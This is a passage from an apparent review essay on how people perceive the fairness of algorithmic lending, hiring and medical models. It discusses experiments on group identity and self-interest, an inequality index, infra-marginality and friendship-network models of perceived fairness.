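In the 2024 game, disfavoured participants applied and invested about as much as everyone else but thought less of the model. What people do is often better evidence than what they say, but in this case a bank could not have learned whether customers found its model fair by checking whether they kept coming back.

The number of attempts to improve is particularly easy to misread. If both groups pay to raise their scores equally often, the bank might conclude that both believe in the system. But a disfavoured applicant who wants the same chance of a loan as a favoured one has to raise her score enough to make up 20 percentage points, so part of what she spends offsets the bias. The groups can pay equally often even when one is trying to gain an advantage and the other is trying to catch up.

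Low engagement is also an unreliable sign of unfair treatment. Irlenbusch and co-authors ran an experiment on AI hiring, preregistered in November 2024, in which people decided whether to apply. Women the researchers classed as non-competitive received the best evaluations of any subgroup when AI alone assessed candidates, yet they applied least often. They underestimated how well they would do. Competitive men kept applying, and overconfidence led weaker candidates among them to apply.

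An employer who judged that system by its applicant numbers would correctly conclude that it put off non-competitive women, but might also infer that it was marking them down, when in fact it scored them generously. Making the system more generous to these women might not help, since they didn't know how generous it already was. Telling them how similar candidates tend to score might help more.

The contrast with the loan game probably comes from how much people know about their odds. In Gemalmaz and Yin's 2022 study, participants saw the bank's approval rates after every application, and their own odds were the best predictor of how long they stayed. Job applicants usually have to guess their odds, and some groups guess too low, so the number of people who apply depends on their confidence as well as on how the system treats them.

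Engagement is also weaker evidence of what people think of a model when they have no alternative. Participants in the loan game could apply to one bank or to none. If a second bank had offered fairer terms, disfavoured participants might have switched even if they only mildly disliked the first. An experiment with two banks would test whether low fairness ratings predict behaviour when people have a choice, and would better resemble lending in most places.

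When one group applies less often than another, a company can still learn something from its engagement data by comparing members of the two groups who have the same chance of approval. If the difference disappears, poor prospects are the likely cause, and the company can ask whether those prospects are justified. If the difference remains, the disfavoured group may distrust the system or misjudge its chances. To find out which, the company would have to ask people, including those who never applied.

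## Does it matter which group a person really belongs to?

The colours in the loan game meant nothing to participants before they played, but people have years of experience of how others treat their gender or race. That experience might make them quicker to object to bias against their group, or so used to bias that one more example has little effect on them. The 2024 loan experiment with real gender was too imprecise to show whether women objected more than men did to a model that favoured men, but other researchers have compared how members of different groups judge the same algorithm.

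### Worse off as a person or as a member of a group

Psychologists call one common reaction to inequality relative deprivation. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *Relative Deprivation*, define it as the judgement that one is worse off than some standard, accompanied by anger and resentment. According to Smith and Huo (2014), in *Relative Deprivation*, people's responses depend partly on whether they experience the disadvantage as individuals or as members of a group. A blue applicant who doesn't get a loan might think "I deserved that loan" or "this bank doesn't lend to blues". People can also resent a disadvantage on behalf of a group they don't belong to. Akay (2025), in *When AI Discriminates*, cites research in which men who thought women were worse off at work were more willing to act for women's equality.

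People often report more discrimination against their group than against themselves. Carney, Banaji and Krieger (2009), in *Implicit Measures Reveal Evidence of Personal Discrimination*, trace this finding to work by Crosby in 1982. They describe a study in which Black men in Miami rated discrimination on a ten-point scale. The men's ratings were higher for their group than for themselves, by about 2 points for employment and about 5 points for housing. Carney and colleagues also asked 24 women at Harvard how often women face gender discrimination and how often they had faced it themselves. On a four-point scale, the average was 3.1 for women in general and 2.4 for themselves.

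Crosby thought people reported less discrimination against themselves than against their group to protect themselves from a painful idea. Consistent with this, Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues found that African immigrants and women who reported more discrimination against themselves had lower self-esteem, while those who reported more against their group had higher self-esteem, perhaps because they felt less alone. But *Comparative processes in personal and group judgments* (1999) reports a similar gap for privilege, and attributes both gaps to people judging themselves and their group by different comparisons. For example, a woman might compare herself with other women, but compare women as a group with men.

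Some of the gap may come from correct reasoning about the odds. In the first loan experiment, the bias lowers the approval rate for blues from 50% to 35%. About 15 of every 100 blues therefore miss out on a loan because of the bias, while it makes no difference to the result for the other 85. Even the 15 can't be sure that the bias affected them, because the unbiased bank also refuses many people. A member of a disadvantaged group can reasonably believe that a system is biased against her group without believing that it has harmed her.

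So researchers may get different answers depending on whether they ask if an algorithm is fair to groups or fair "to you".

### Women and an algorithm that favours men

If people judge algorithms by what they stand to gain, women should object more than men to one that favours men. Before collecting data, Utz preregistered this prediction, which she tested in two experiments. In the first, 594 people saw what percentage of each group had mistakenly received loans they couldn't repay. The figures were 8.4% for women and 8.3% for men under the unbiased algorithm, and 6.2% and 10.8% under the one that favoured men. A third algorithm favoured married people over single people by the same margin. The second experiment, with 399 people, left out the third algorithm and widened the gap between the sexes, to 4.2% for women and 12.8% for men.

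The table shows how strongly participants agreed, from 1 to 7, that the algorithm "disadvantages certain groups".

| | Unbiased | Favours men | Favours married people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, men | 4.49 | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| First experiment, women | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.47 |
| Second experiment, men | 4.20 | 5.24 | not tested |
| Second experiment, women | 4.65 | 5.28 | not tested |

Women and men gave the algorithm that favoured men almost the same ratings. Across the two experiments combined, the women's average was probably between 0.3 points below the men's and 0.2 points above it, so a large difference is unlikely. But in both experiments, women rated the unbiased algorithm about half a point more discriminatory than men did.

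Because women started from a higher rating, bias changed their answers less. It raised men's ratings by 0.71 and 1.04 points in the two experiments, and women's by 0.06 and 0.63. The difference between these increases isn't statistically significant in the second experiment alone (p = 0.17), but the two experiments together give an estimate of about half a point, with a rough 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.9.

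This is evidence against an effect of self-interest, but the experiments were unlikely to detect one because no participant was actually granted or refused a loan. Also, whether an algorithm disadvantages certain groups is largely a question of fact, so a man could agree that it does and still be happy with his advantage.

### Did participants understand the table?

In the first experiment, many participants misread the unbiased algorithm's error rates as well as the biased one's. Only 30% of those who saw the unbiased algorithm said it treated all groups equally, while 29% thought it favoured men and 24% thought it favoured women. If women were more likely than men to think it favoured men, this confusion could explain why women rated it as more discriminatory than men did, but Utz doesn't break these answers down by gender.

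Understanding improved in the second experiment, where about 59% of participants correctly described the unbiased algorithm and 77% the biased one. Among those who answered correctly, women still rated the unbiased algorithm 0.84 points more discriminatory than men did. The corresponding difference in the first experiment was 0.80 points, based on only 61 people. Participants who answer correctly may differ from those who don't, so these comparisons lose some of the benefit of random assignment. Still, they make it unlikely that confusion explains the whole difference.

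The phrase "certain groups" is also ambiguous. Utz had told participants that the algorithm also used information about race, age, salary and housing, so a woman could understand that it treated women and men alike and still suspect that it disadvantaged poor people or racial minorities. Women also rated the algorithm that favoured married people 0.57 points more discriminatory than men did, so they may have been more suspicious of algorithms in general rather than especially worried about bias against women.

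Marital status offers another test of self-interest. Single people rated the algorithm that favoured married people 0.34 points more discriminatory than married people did, but they also rated the unbiased one 0.20 points more discriminatory. Their own disadvantage might therefore explain only the remaining 0.14 points, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Seeing bias without rejecting the algorithm

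Utz also asked whether it was acceptable for the algorithm to make loan decisions. In each experiment, ratings were only about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale when the algorithm was biased, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the effect is probably real because the two experiments gave such similar results. Ratings were below the middle of the scale even for the unbiased algorithm, so many participants may have objected to any algorithm making such decisions.

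The men recognised the bias but hardly changed their minds about whether the algorithm should decide. Utz sees this as a subtle form of self-interest, but the women hardly changed their minds either. Men's ratings fell by 0.19 and 0.25 points in the two experiments, and women's by 0.23 and 0.19. Among participants in the second experiment who had understood the table, men's ratings fell by 0.64 points and women's by 0.26. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what self-interest would predict.

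Akay found a similar gap between noticing discrimination and wanting to do something about it. Participants in Turkey and the United States read about AI discriminating against women, people discriminating against women, or an unrelated topic. They saw AI as less threatening to women than human discriminators, but more threatening than participants who read the unrelated text did. Reading about either kind of discrimination didn't make people more willing to act for women's equal treatment.

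### Whose loss looks like discrimination?

Race seems to matter more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, who asked people to imagine that an automated system had treated them worse than a friend of another race, or the friend worse than them. The 162 participants of colour found the result less fair when they were the victim. The 442 White participants rated it about equally fair in both cases, but they trusted the system more and questioned the result less when they were the victim.

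The victim's race probably helps explain why White participants minded discrimination less when it happened to them than when it happened to a friend. Every White participant chose a friend of colour, so replacing the friend with the participant also replaced a victim of colour with a White one. Among participants of colour, 58% chose a White friend, so for most of them the victim changed from a White person to a person of colour.

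Some simple algebra can roughly separate the two influences. Let s be the effect of being the victim oneself, and r the effect of the victim being a person of colour. If both are the same for everyone, then:

change among White participants = s − r

change among participants of colour = s + 0.58r

The second equation has 0.58 because the victim's race changed from White to non-White only for the 58% with a White friend. For the other 42%, the victim was a person of colour either way. The table gives the published changes on seven-point scales, followed by the values of s and r they imply.

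| Rating | Change among participants of colour | Change among White participants | Being the victim oneself (s) | Victim is a person of colour (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair "for you" | −0.48 | +0.05 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| Trust in the system | −0.40 | +0.28 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Result is questionable | +0.47 | −0.68 | +0.05 | +0.73 |
| Negative emotion | +0.79 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Likely in everyday life | +0.11 | −0.82 | −0.23 | +0.59 |

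The victim's race seems to have strongly affected whether people judged a result questionable, while being the victim themselves seems to have had almost no effect. Both factors mattered when researchers asked people about their own emotions or what was fair for them. This suggests that self-interest affects people's judgements mainly when the question is personal.

The last row resembles the gap between personal and group discrimination. When the victim's race was the same, people thought such treatment was slightly less likely to happen to them than to a friend. The evidence is weak, though (p is about 0.07).

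It is probably too simple to assume that everyone has the same s and r. If they did, participants of colour who chose another person of colour should have questioned the result about equally whoever the victim was. Kim and colleagues report that these participants also questioned it more when they were the victim, though perhaps less strongly than those who chose a White friend. Being the victim may therefore matter more to people of colour than to White people. But this subgroup had only 68 people, and some of them, such as Black participants who chose an Asian friend, were still comparing people of different races.

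The victim's race apparently matters so much because participants used what they knew about discrimination to decide whether they were looking at an example of it. The scenarios describe unequal treatment but don't give a reason for it. A White participant who gets a higher interest rate than her Black friend may assume that something in her credit history explains it, but she may suspect racial bias if her friend gets the higher rate. When asked how likely the unfavourable results were in everyday life, White participants gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 7 when they were the victim and 4.3 when the friend was.

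Fairness ratings also depended on the kind of decision. They were lowest for higher insurance premiums, lower-paid job recommendations and higher interest rates. Participants found it fairer when a company hired only one of two candidates who had done equally well in an automated interview, and they thought this was the most likely of the nine situations. Perhaps they could more easily imagine an innocent explanation, since a company with one vacancy has to reject somebody.

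### Reminding people of past discrimination

In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) explicitly told 716 Americans that a hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. Half the participants first read two paragraphs about past and present racial discrimination in hiring.

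Reading about discrimination made no difference on average, but White participants and others reacted in opposite ways. Among the 372 White participants, it lowered ratings of the fairness of the algorithm's scores from −1.32 to −1.59 on a scale from −3 to 3. Among the 344 others, it raised them from −1.56 to −1.17. Ratings of the procedure and of how respectfully the algorithm treated applicants followed the same pattern.

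Everyone still thought the algorithm was unfair. But participants of colour became less likely to say the company shouldn't use it, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, while White participants became more likely to say so, by about 0.31.

Self-interest doesn't explain why people of colour would become more tolerant of an algorithm that discriminates against Black applicants. Only 127 of the 344 participants of colour were Black, and almost as many were Asian, so some weren't in the group the algorithm harmed. But Lima and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they divide participants into narrower racial groups.

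Lima and colleagues plausibly suggest that reading about biased employers made the algorithm look better by comparison. Utz cites research in which women who feared prejudice from human evaluators preferred an algorithm, often because they wrongly assumed it would be more objective. People who expect discrimination may distrust an algorithm when they compare it with an ideal system, yet prefer it to a person they think is prejudiced.

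White participants may have needed a reminder of racial injustice, which other participants already had in mind. The text doesn't seem to have taught them anything new, because it didn't change how strongly they believed that such injustice exists. They may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced after reading about discrimination by White employers. Lima and colleagues doubt that participants simply gave the answers the text seemed to call for, because then everyone should have become more critical. But White participants may have felt more pressure than others to condemn the algorithm.

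The reaction among White participants is also less certain than the difference between the two groups. Judging from the published errors, only the drop in their ratings of the procedure is statistically significant on its own. White participants who read about injustice also described themselves as more liberal than those who didn't, which Lima and colleagues attribute to an unlucky random assignment. They found no sign that politics explained the racial differences in ratings, but the experiment would be worth repeating with a sample balanced by political views.

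### When do people blame the company?

An algorithm can disadvantage a group for several reasons, and people may object to some more than others. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied members of protected classes, groups that the law protects from discrimination. They propose that people react most strongly when an algorithm seems to sort people by social category, as a prejudiced person would.

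They tested this with three causes of bias. Training data may underrepresent a group. An algorithm may also use a proxy, such as a postcode that reveals a person's likely race, or a statistical rule based on facts about how a group has behaved. In each experiment, some participants read that the algorithm had discriminated against their group, and others read that it had favoured their group. Half of each set learned the cause. The table shows the average rating of the organisation, from 1 to 7, among participants who read that the algorithm had discriminated against their group.

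| Participants and setting | Cause tested | Rating with the cause | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans, access to a hospital by facial recognition | Unrepresentative data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans, car insurance premiums | Proxy | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women, online courses at a university | Statistical rule | 4.66 | 4.11 |

Participants were less willing to recommend the hospital when unrepresentative data had caused the discrimination, and thought worse of the insurer when it had used a proxy. They thought better of the university when the algorithm had used a statistical rule. All three differences were statistically significant. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people's reactions to bias depended on who had built the algorithm, so people may care about the source of a bias as well as its size.

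The three causes aren't directly comparable because each was tested in a different setting, and the differences between settings are larger than the effects of the causes. When participants didn't know the cause, the insurer that discriminated against their group scored 1.85 points lower than the one that favoured it. The hospital scored 0.28 points higher when it discriminated against their group, though this could be chance. People may care more about paying extra for insurance than about whether a machine lets new doctors into a hospital.

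The evidence that people object to human-like sorting is also modest. In another experiment, 191 women rated a company 1.02 points lower when its hiring algorithm had discriminated against women than when it had favoured them. The belief that the algorithm used stereotypes about women, such as that they are emotional, statistically accounted for only about a fifth of this difference. The rest must have another explanation, perhaps that participants simply thought the discrimination was harmful.

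Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also analysed 2,244 complaints by older Americans to a financial regulator about algorithms, software or other automated systems. Complaints that mentioned discrimination or unfairness were more negative in tone. But a complaint containing words like "unfair" or "prejudice" is likely to score as negative whatever caused the problem, so this finding adds little to the evidence from the experiments.

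These participants had nothing personal at stake, but we can't tell whether they reacted out of loyalty to their group or because they dislike discrimination, as people outside the group might. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti didn't ask men about discrimination against women, or White people about discrimination against African Americans. In Utz's experiments, men recognised bias against women as readily as women did.

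### Self-interest, group identity or expectation?

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain most of these reactions. Women didn't object more than men to the algorithm that favoured men, and White participants didn't object more when a system treated them worse than it treated a friend. Self-interest seems to have mattered mainly when Kim and colleagues asked people about their emotions and what was fair for them. It could matter much more in real decisions, since participants in Wang and colleagues' study gave much lower ratings after failing the supposed Masters qualification.

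Group identity, a person's attachment to their group, would make people object on the group's behalf even when they had nothing to lose. This might explain why participants of colour questioned a result more when they were the victim, even if their friend was also a person of colour. But it doesn't explain why White participants showed no such loyalty, unless identity matters more to members of disadvantaged groups. Neither Utz nor Kim and colleagues report how strongly participants identified with their gender or race. If identity matters, the strongest reactions should come from people who identify most with the group the algorithm harms.

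People's expectations of algorithms explain more of the pattern. In a 2018 Pew survey cited by Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 45% of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of White respondents. If women also expect algorithms to discriminate, they should be more suspicious of an unbiased one and learn less from a table that reveals bias. Utz found both. Claure and colleagues found a similar pattern in their robot game, where the sides did not differ in gender or race. Players who had expected favouritism distinguished less sharply between a biased robot and an unbiased one.

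Expectations should matter most when people have to guess whether an algorithm is biased. When Lima and colleagues stated plainly that the algorithm discriminated, without mentioning past injustice, White participants and others gave similar ratings on most measures. White participants and participants of colour disagreed when the scenarios gave no reason for the unequal treatment. Men and women also agreed about the algorithm that favoured men, but disagreed when the table showed no bias.

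This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. Researchers also can't learn from participants' race and gender whether experience itself changes what people expect, because groups differ in many other ways. They could instead create the experience in an experiment by randomly assigning people to a colour, having some of them spend several rounds with a bank that disfavours their colour, and then sending everyone to a new bank that treats both colours alike. If being disfavoured makes people suspicious, those who were disfavoured should rate the new bank as less fair than people who never used the first bank do, even though the new bank has never treated them worse than anyone else.

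## Why can a model that treats two groups alike still seem unfair?

Some people would distrust almost any model. In Utz's experiments, women rated even the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory than men rated it. Workers who failed the supposed Masters qualification thought less of the algorithm that rejected them, and a bank that refuses most applicants may displease both reds and blues. But there are also better reasons to object. Equality between groups only constrains averages, so people can still have complaints about how the model treats members of the same group.

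### Inequality within groups

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that decides about ten people in three groups. It approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. One group has four members, only one of whom deserves approval. The model refuses her and approves two of the other three. She could complain that two less deserving people were approved and she wasn't, and the equal approval rates across groups would not answer that complaint.

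To measure this kind of unfairness, Speicher and colleagues assign each person a benefit:

benefit = decision − merit + 1

The decision is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Merit is 1 for someone who deserves approval and 0 for someone who doesn't. Anyone who gets the decision they deserve therefore has a benefit of 1, while an undeserved refusal gives 0 and an undeserved approval gives 2.

They then apply an index that economists use to measure inequality of income:

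inequality = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

Here n is the number of people, bᵢ is the benefit of person i, and μ is the average benefit. The result is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their average, and it is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. The model in the example makes two mistakes of each kind and scores 0.2, while another model that makes three of each scores 0.3.

We can calculate the same index for Gemalmaz and Yin's loan bank if we assume that a high credit score means an applicant deserves a loan. Out of every 100 applicants, the unbiased bank wrongly refuses 15 high scorers, wrongly approves 15 low scorers and gives the other 70 the decision they deserve. The average benefit is 1 and the variance is 0.30, so the index is 0.15. The biased bank makes the same total number of each kind of mistake, so its index is also 0.15.

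The index has two parts. Inequality between groups is what would remain if everyone received her group's average benefit, and inequality within groups is the rest. At the biased bank, the average benefit is 1.15 for reds and 0.85 for blues, so:

inequality between groups = ½ × [(1.15² + 0.85²)/2 − 1] ≈ 0.011

| | Unbiased bank | Biased bank |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0 | 0.011 |
| Within groups | 0.150 | 0.139 |
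| Total | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Replacing the biased bank with the unbiased one would remove every difference between reds and blues, but total inequality would stay exactly the same. Over 90% of the biased bank's inequality was within the groups.

Most of the inequality at the unbiased bank comes from luck. The model gives every high scorer a 70% chance of a loan, so it satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness, provided that only the score category matters. But out of ten reds with a score of 700, about seven get a loan and three don't. Speicher and colleagues' index counts this as inequality because it compares what people actually get, while Dwork and colleagues compare people's chances. If we put chances into the index's benefit formula instead of decisions, the index falls to 0.045 for the unbiased bank and 0.058 for the biased one. The biased bank is therefore more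 unequal only if we leave luck out.

People may accept luck when they know they are in a lottery. But Gemalmaz and Yin told participants that an AI model made the decisions, so a high scorer who missed out could easily suspect a mistake.

Closing the gap between groups can even increase total inequality. Speicher and colleagues used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants to train a series of models, each with a tighter limit on the gap between White and other defendants in how often they were wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. As the gap closed, inequality among White defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range total inequality rose too. For models that must meet a given standard of accuracy, they also prove that minimising only the inequality between groups adds more inequality within groups than it removes between them, unless the model with the least total inequality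 also has the least inequality between groups.

The index is still in use, but the terms for what it measures can be confusing. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes the within-group part as measuring individual fairness, whereas Speicher and colleagues call the total "individual unfairness". Neither measure is the same as Dwork and colleagues' principle.

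### What the index leaves out

A low figure for inequality between groups doesn't mean the bias is small. Suppose the bank lent to every red and to no blue. The index would be 0.25, but only half of that would be inequality between the groups. The other half would come from differences between high and low scorers of the same colour, since low-scoring reds get more than they deserve and high-scoring reds get only what they deserve. For one model of the COMPAS data, Speicher and colleagues found that total inequality reached almost 0.6 at some settings, while inequality between groups never exceeded about 0.01. They suggest this is because there are far fewer groups than people. When they divided defendants more finely, by combinations of race, gender and age, inequality between groups made up a larger share of the total.

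The index also doesn't depend on which group gains. If the biased bank favoured blues instead of reds, its score would stay the same. So the index can't explain why favoured and disfavoured participants rated the same bank differently.

The score does depend on how many applicants the bank approves. A bank that approved everyone would be right about half its applicants, as would a bank that refused everyone. But the first would score 0.056, much better than the unbiased bank, while the second would score 0.5. The gap between the applicants with high and low benefits is 1 in both cases, but it is larger relative to the average benefit when everyone is refused. Speicher and colleagues show that approving everyone can be the fairest policy by their index even when only a small minority deserves approval, if the model can't tell who they are.

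Participants in the 2022 follow-up experiment may also have rewarded generosity, so their ratings can be compared with the index. The index is 0.117 for the bank that disfavoured their group, 0.150 for the unbiased bank and 0.187 for the bank that favoured their group. Participants rated the bank that disfavoured their group highest, which is consistent with the index, but they rated the unbiased bank lowest, even though its index value is in the middle. The differences in ratings were too uncertain for this to be much of a test.

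People can dispute the benefit formula. Speicher and colleagues assume that the data correctly show who deserves what, but someone who thinks credit scores are biased won't accept that. They also set the values so that, compared with a correct decision, a wrong refusal lowers a person's benefit by as much as an undeserved approval raises it, though they say other values may suit other settings. A person wrongly refused a loan may well mind more than an undeserving applicant enjoys getting one.

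### When the groups differ to begin with

When one group has better credit scores than the other, a bank can treat the two groups alike in one sense only by treating them differently in another. In the earlier case, 80 of 100 reds have high scores but only 40 of 100 blues do. A bank that approves only the high scorers, and all of them, makes no mistakes, so its inequality index is 0, but it approves twice as many reds as blues. To approve 60 of each, it would have to refuse 20 reds with high scores and approve 20 blues with low ones. The approval rates would then be equal, but the index would rise to 0.10.

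A red applicant who loses her loan this way can complain that the bank lent to people with worse scores. If the bank keeps its original rule, a blue applicant can complain that her group gets half as many loans.

Tong and colleagues studied a version of this problem, which researchers call infra-marginality. It arises when a fairness measure differs between groups because the groups themselves differ, which may or may not reflect discrimination. Their cancer-prediction survey conveyed such differences through the accuracy of models trained separately on each race. They didn't show how common cancer was in each race because they thought this would confuse people. If cancer is rare in a group, even a model that always predicts "no cancer" will be right most of the time.

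The 85 participants each answered 28 questions, which paired seven versions of the accuracy figures with four versions of how much training data the hospital had for each race. In every question, they rated the three kinds of combined system described earlier: one with equal accuracy at the higher level, one with equal accuracy at the average level, and one that kept the gap.

| What participants knew about the separate models | What they rated as fairest |
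|---|---|
| Nothing | Equal accuracy at the higher level |
| Equally accurate for both races | Equal accuracy, at either level |
| 10 points more accurate for one race | Keeping the gap |

The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the alternative was equal accuracy at the average level. It was weaker when the alternative was equal accuracy at the higher level, where the p-value was below 0.1 in three of four cases.

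The second comparison is more surprising. Suppose the separate models are 95% accurate for Race A and 85% accurate for Race B. A system that is 95% accurate for both would make ten more correct predictions per 100 Race B patients without harming Race A. Someone who prefers to keep the gap is therefore choosing worse care for Race B that benefits no one else.

Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each system by how far it departed from the original figures. Another possibility is that participants, most of whom rated their own knowledge of machine learning as fairly high, doubted that a combined model could suddenly do so much better for Race B. Asking participants how realistic each system seemed would help to tell these explanations apart.

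### Does it matter why the groups differ?

Tong and colleagues didn't tell participants what had caused the gap, but the amount of training data could suggest a cause. If the hospital had 3 or 20 times as much data for the race it served better, the gap might simply reflect poor data collection. Participants still gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap, but its lead over the other systems wasn't statistically significant.

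If the hospital had less data for the race it served better, a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap. Cancer might instead be harder to predict in the other race. In this case, the system that kept the gap was significantly ahead in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues conclude that people find a gap more acceptable when it seems to come from the difficulty of the task rather than from unbalanced data.

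This is plausible, but it rests on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one, which Gelman warned about. Tong and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two patterns differ. They also used tests meant for separate groups of people, although the same participants rated all three systems. Someone who strongly favours equality will probably rate the equal systems high and the system with a gap low, and tests that ignore this link can make the results look more certain than they are.

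Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and data-quality checks removed more than half of those who did. One check excluded people whose answers to repeated questions differed by more than 1.5 points on average. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may also have removed people who couldn't decide what was fair.

Being equally accurate for two groups is also different from approving them equally often. Patients of any race want a correct diagnosis, but loan applicants want a loan, whether or not they deserve it. People who accept that a model predicts cancer better for one race might still object if a bank approves loans for one race more often. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* cites research in which people preferred loan decisions that took account of each applicant's payback rate. It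 also cites a study in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates for different groups. People may therefore want different kinds of equality in different settings.

### Comparing oneself with friends

Most borrowers never see a bank's approval rates for different groups. They are more likely to know whether their friends got loans. *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian, 2020) gives an example in which seven students with similar qualifications apply to a prestigious university and three get in. One rejected student sees that all his friends got in, so he had more reason to expect a place than another rejected student whose friends did less well. The university rejected both, but he is more likely to find the decision unfair.

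The rule that Charpentier proposes for perceived fairness is similar. In symbols, person i finds a decision fair if:

average of h(j) among the people j she knows ≤ h(i)

h can be either a person's chance of approval or the decision itself, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. When h is the decision, the rule is very strict, because a person who is refused a loan finds the bank unfair if she knows even one person who got one. Anyone who gets a loan finds the bank fair.

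Two groups can have the same approval rate but very different opinions about whether it is fair. Suppose ten reds and ten blues with the same credit score apply for loans, and the bank approves two of each colour. The two successful reds know only each other, and the eight unsuccessful reds know only one another. Each successful blue knows a different four of the unsuccessful blues, and the blues have no other acquaintances. All ten reds find the bank fair, but the eight unsuccessful blues find it unfair.

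None of the blues in this example knows a red, so they aren't complaining about the other group. They feel worse treated because the successful blues are popular. Someone with many friends is part of many people's comparisons, and if popular people also tend to get loans, success will look more common than it is. Charpentier connects this with the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. The size of the distortion is:

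average among contacts = average among everyone + Cov(contacts, outcome) / average number of contacts

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with more contacts tend to do better. For the blues, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.48/1.6 = 0.5. If we listed everyone's contacts, half of the names on the list would belong to people with loans, although only a fifth of blues have one. (Charpentier presents this as the average of what each person sees, but that is higher still in this case. The eight unsuccessful blues see only success and the two successful ones see only failure, which makes an average of 80%.)

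### Can segregation hide bias?

Charpentier argues that when people mostly know members of their own group, the two groups' perceptions of fairness move further apart, even if the bank approves both at the same rate. He calls this tendency homophily, and in his main theorem, the gap in perceptions grows in proportion to it.

But the theorem is less useful for equal groups. Charpentier notes that the main term in his equation disappears when both groups have the same average chance of approval. The gap must then come from something else, such as a link between success and popularity like the one among the blues.

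His simulation doesn't answer the question either. It covers 400 people whose outcomes depend partly on how many contacts they have and partly on their group. He reports that the overall gap between the groups stays close to zero, but by his description, group membership alone gives one group an average advantage of about 23 percentage points. Unless that description is wrong, the simulation doesn't show what happens when the groups do equally well.

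Segregation can also hide a model's bias. Masrour and colleagues assume that people compare themselves only with contacts who have the same merit. At the biased bank, a blue applicant with a high score has a 50% chance of a loan, while a red applicant with a high score has a 90% chance. If the blue applicant knows the red one, she has grounds to feel unfairly treated. If she knows only blues, everyone she knows with her score has the same chance as she does, and the bank looks fair. Masrour and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this to make a biased system seem fair.

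Whether a model seems fair therefore depends heavily on which friends people compare themselves with. At the unbiased bank, a low scorer has a 30% chance and a high scorer has a 70% chance. Under Charpentier's rule, a low scorer who knows at least one high scorer will find the bank unfair, even if she accepts that credit scores should count. If the rule of Masrour and colleagues is applied to chances in the same way, she won't find it unfair, because she compares herself only with other low scorers.

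Both papers consider what happens when people can see beyond their immediate friends. Charpentier proves that as people see more of the network, the share of each group who find the decisions fair approaches that group's approval rate. If the bank approves both groups equally often, the same share of each will end up finding its decisions fair. But if it approves only half of each group, the other half will still find the decisions unfair, because everyone without a loan can now see somebody who got one. In this model, publishing a bank's figures would make the two groups' opinions more equal without necessarily making them more favourable.

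Charpentier offers proofs and a simulation, and leaves tests with real data to future research. Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game could provide such a test fairly easily. After each application, it could show participants the results of five randomly chosen people with the same score, instead of charts for the whole bank. By chance, some participants would see one approval and others would see four. If people follow Charpentier's rule, a rejected applicant should become dissatisfied as soon as she sees one approval, and more approvals should make no difference. Satisfaction seems more likely to fall gradually as the number of approvals rises.

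### People like equal treatment in principle

*Laypeople's Attitudes* found in two experiments that people strongly approve of models that treat groups equally. One experiment asked 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and the other asked 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend people whatever their demographic group. Others read that it favoured historically marginalised groups (an "affirmative" algorithm) or historically privileged ones (a "discriminatory" algorithm), and the rest read nothing about how it treated groups.

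In both settings, participants rated the equal-treatment algorithm as fairer than the affirmative ones, the discriminatory ones and the one they knew nothing about. Their politics, race and gender made no reliable difference to these ratings. They disagreed much more about affirmative algorithms. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported them more. In bail decisions, participants of colour rated them as fairer than White participants did.

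These divisions differed between the two settings. Race had no reliable effect on opinions of the hiring algorithms, and politics had no statistically significant effect on opinions of the bail algorithms. Overall, participants thought the affirmative hiring algorithm was fairer than the discriminatory one, but they rated the two bail algorithms about equally.

The researchers suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. Participants who were more liberal named more kinds of marginalised groups in the hiring experiment, and White participants were less likely to name racial minorities in the bail experiment. These patterns fit the explanation, but they don't show that people's beliefs about marginalisation caused their opinions of the algorithms. A person's politics or experience could explain both.

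The popularity of equal treatment is good evidence that people don't reject it in general. But *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* gave participants only a short description of the algorithm. They didn't see a qualified applicant lose out, learn that one group had better qualifications, or find out that all their friends had got interviews. The description was also ambiguous. An algorithm that is "equally likely" to recommend people from each group might apply the same standard to everyone, or it might recommend the same share of each group. When the groups' qualifications differ, it usually can't do both, so participants who agreed about the description might disagree about the results.

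### Grades or group balance?

In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 people in the United States how a school district had ranked eight students for scholarships, and asked them to rate how fair the ranking was. The top student received $8,000, the next $7,000, and so on down to $1,000. Participants also saw each student's grade and group. The groups were either Black and White or invented colour groups.

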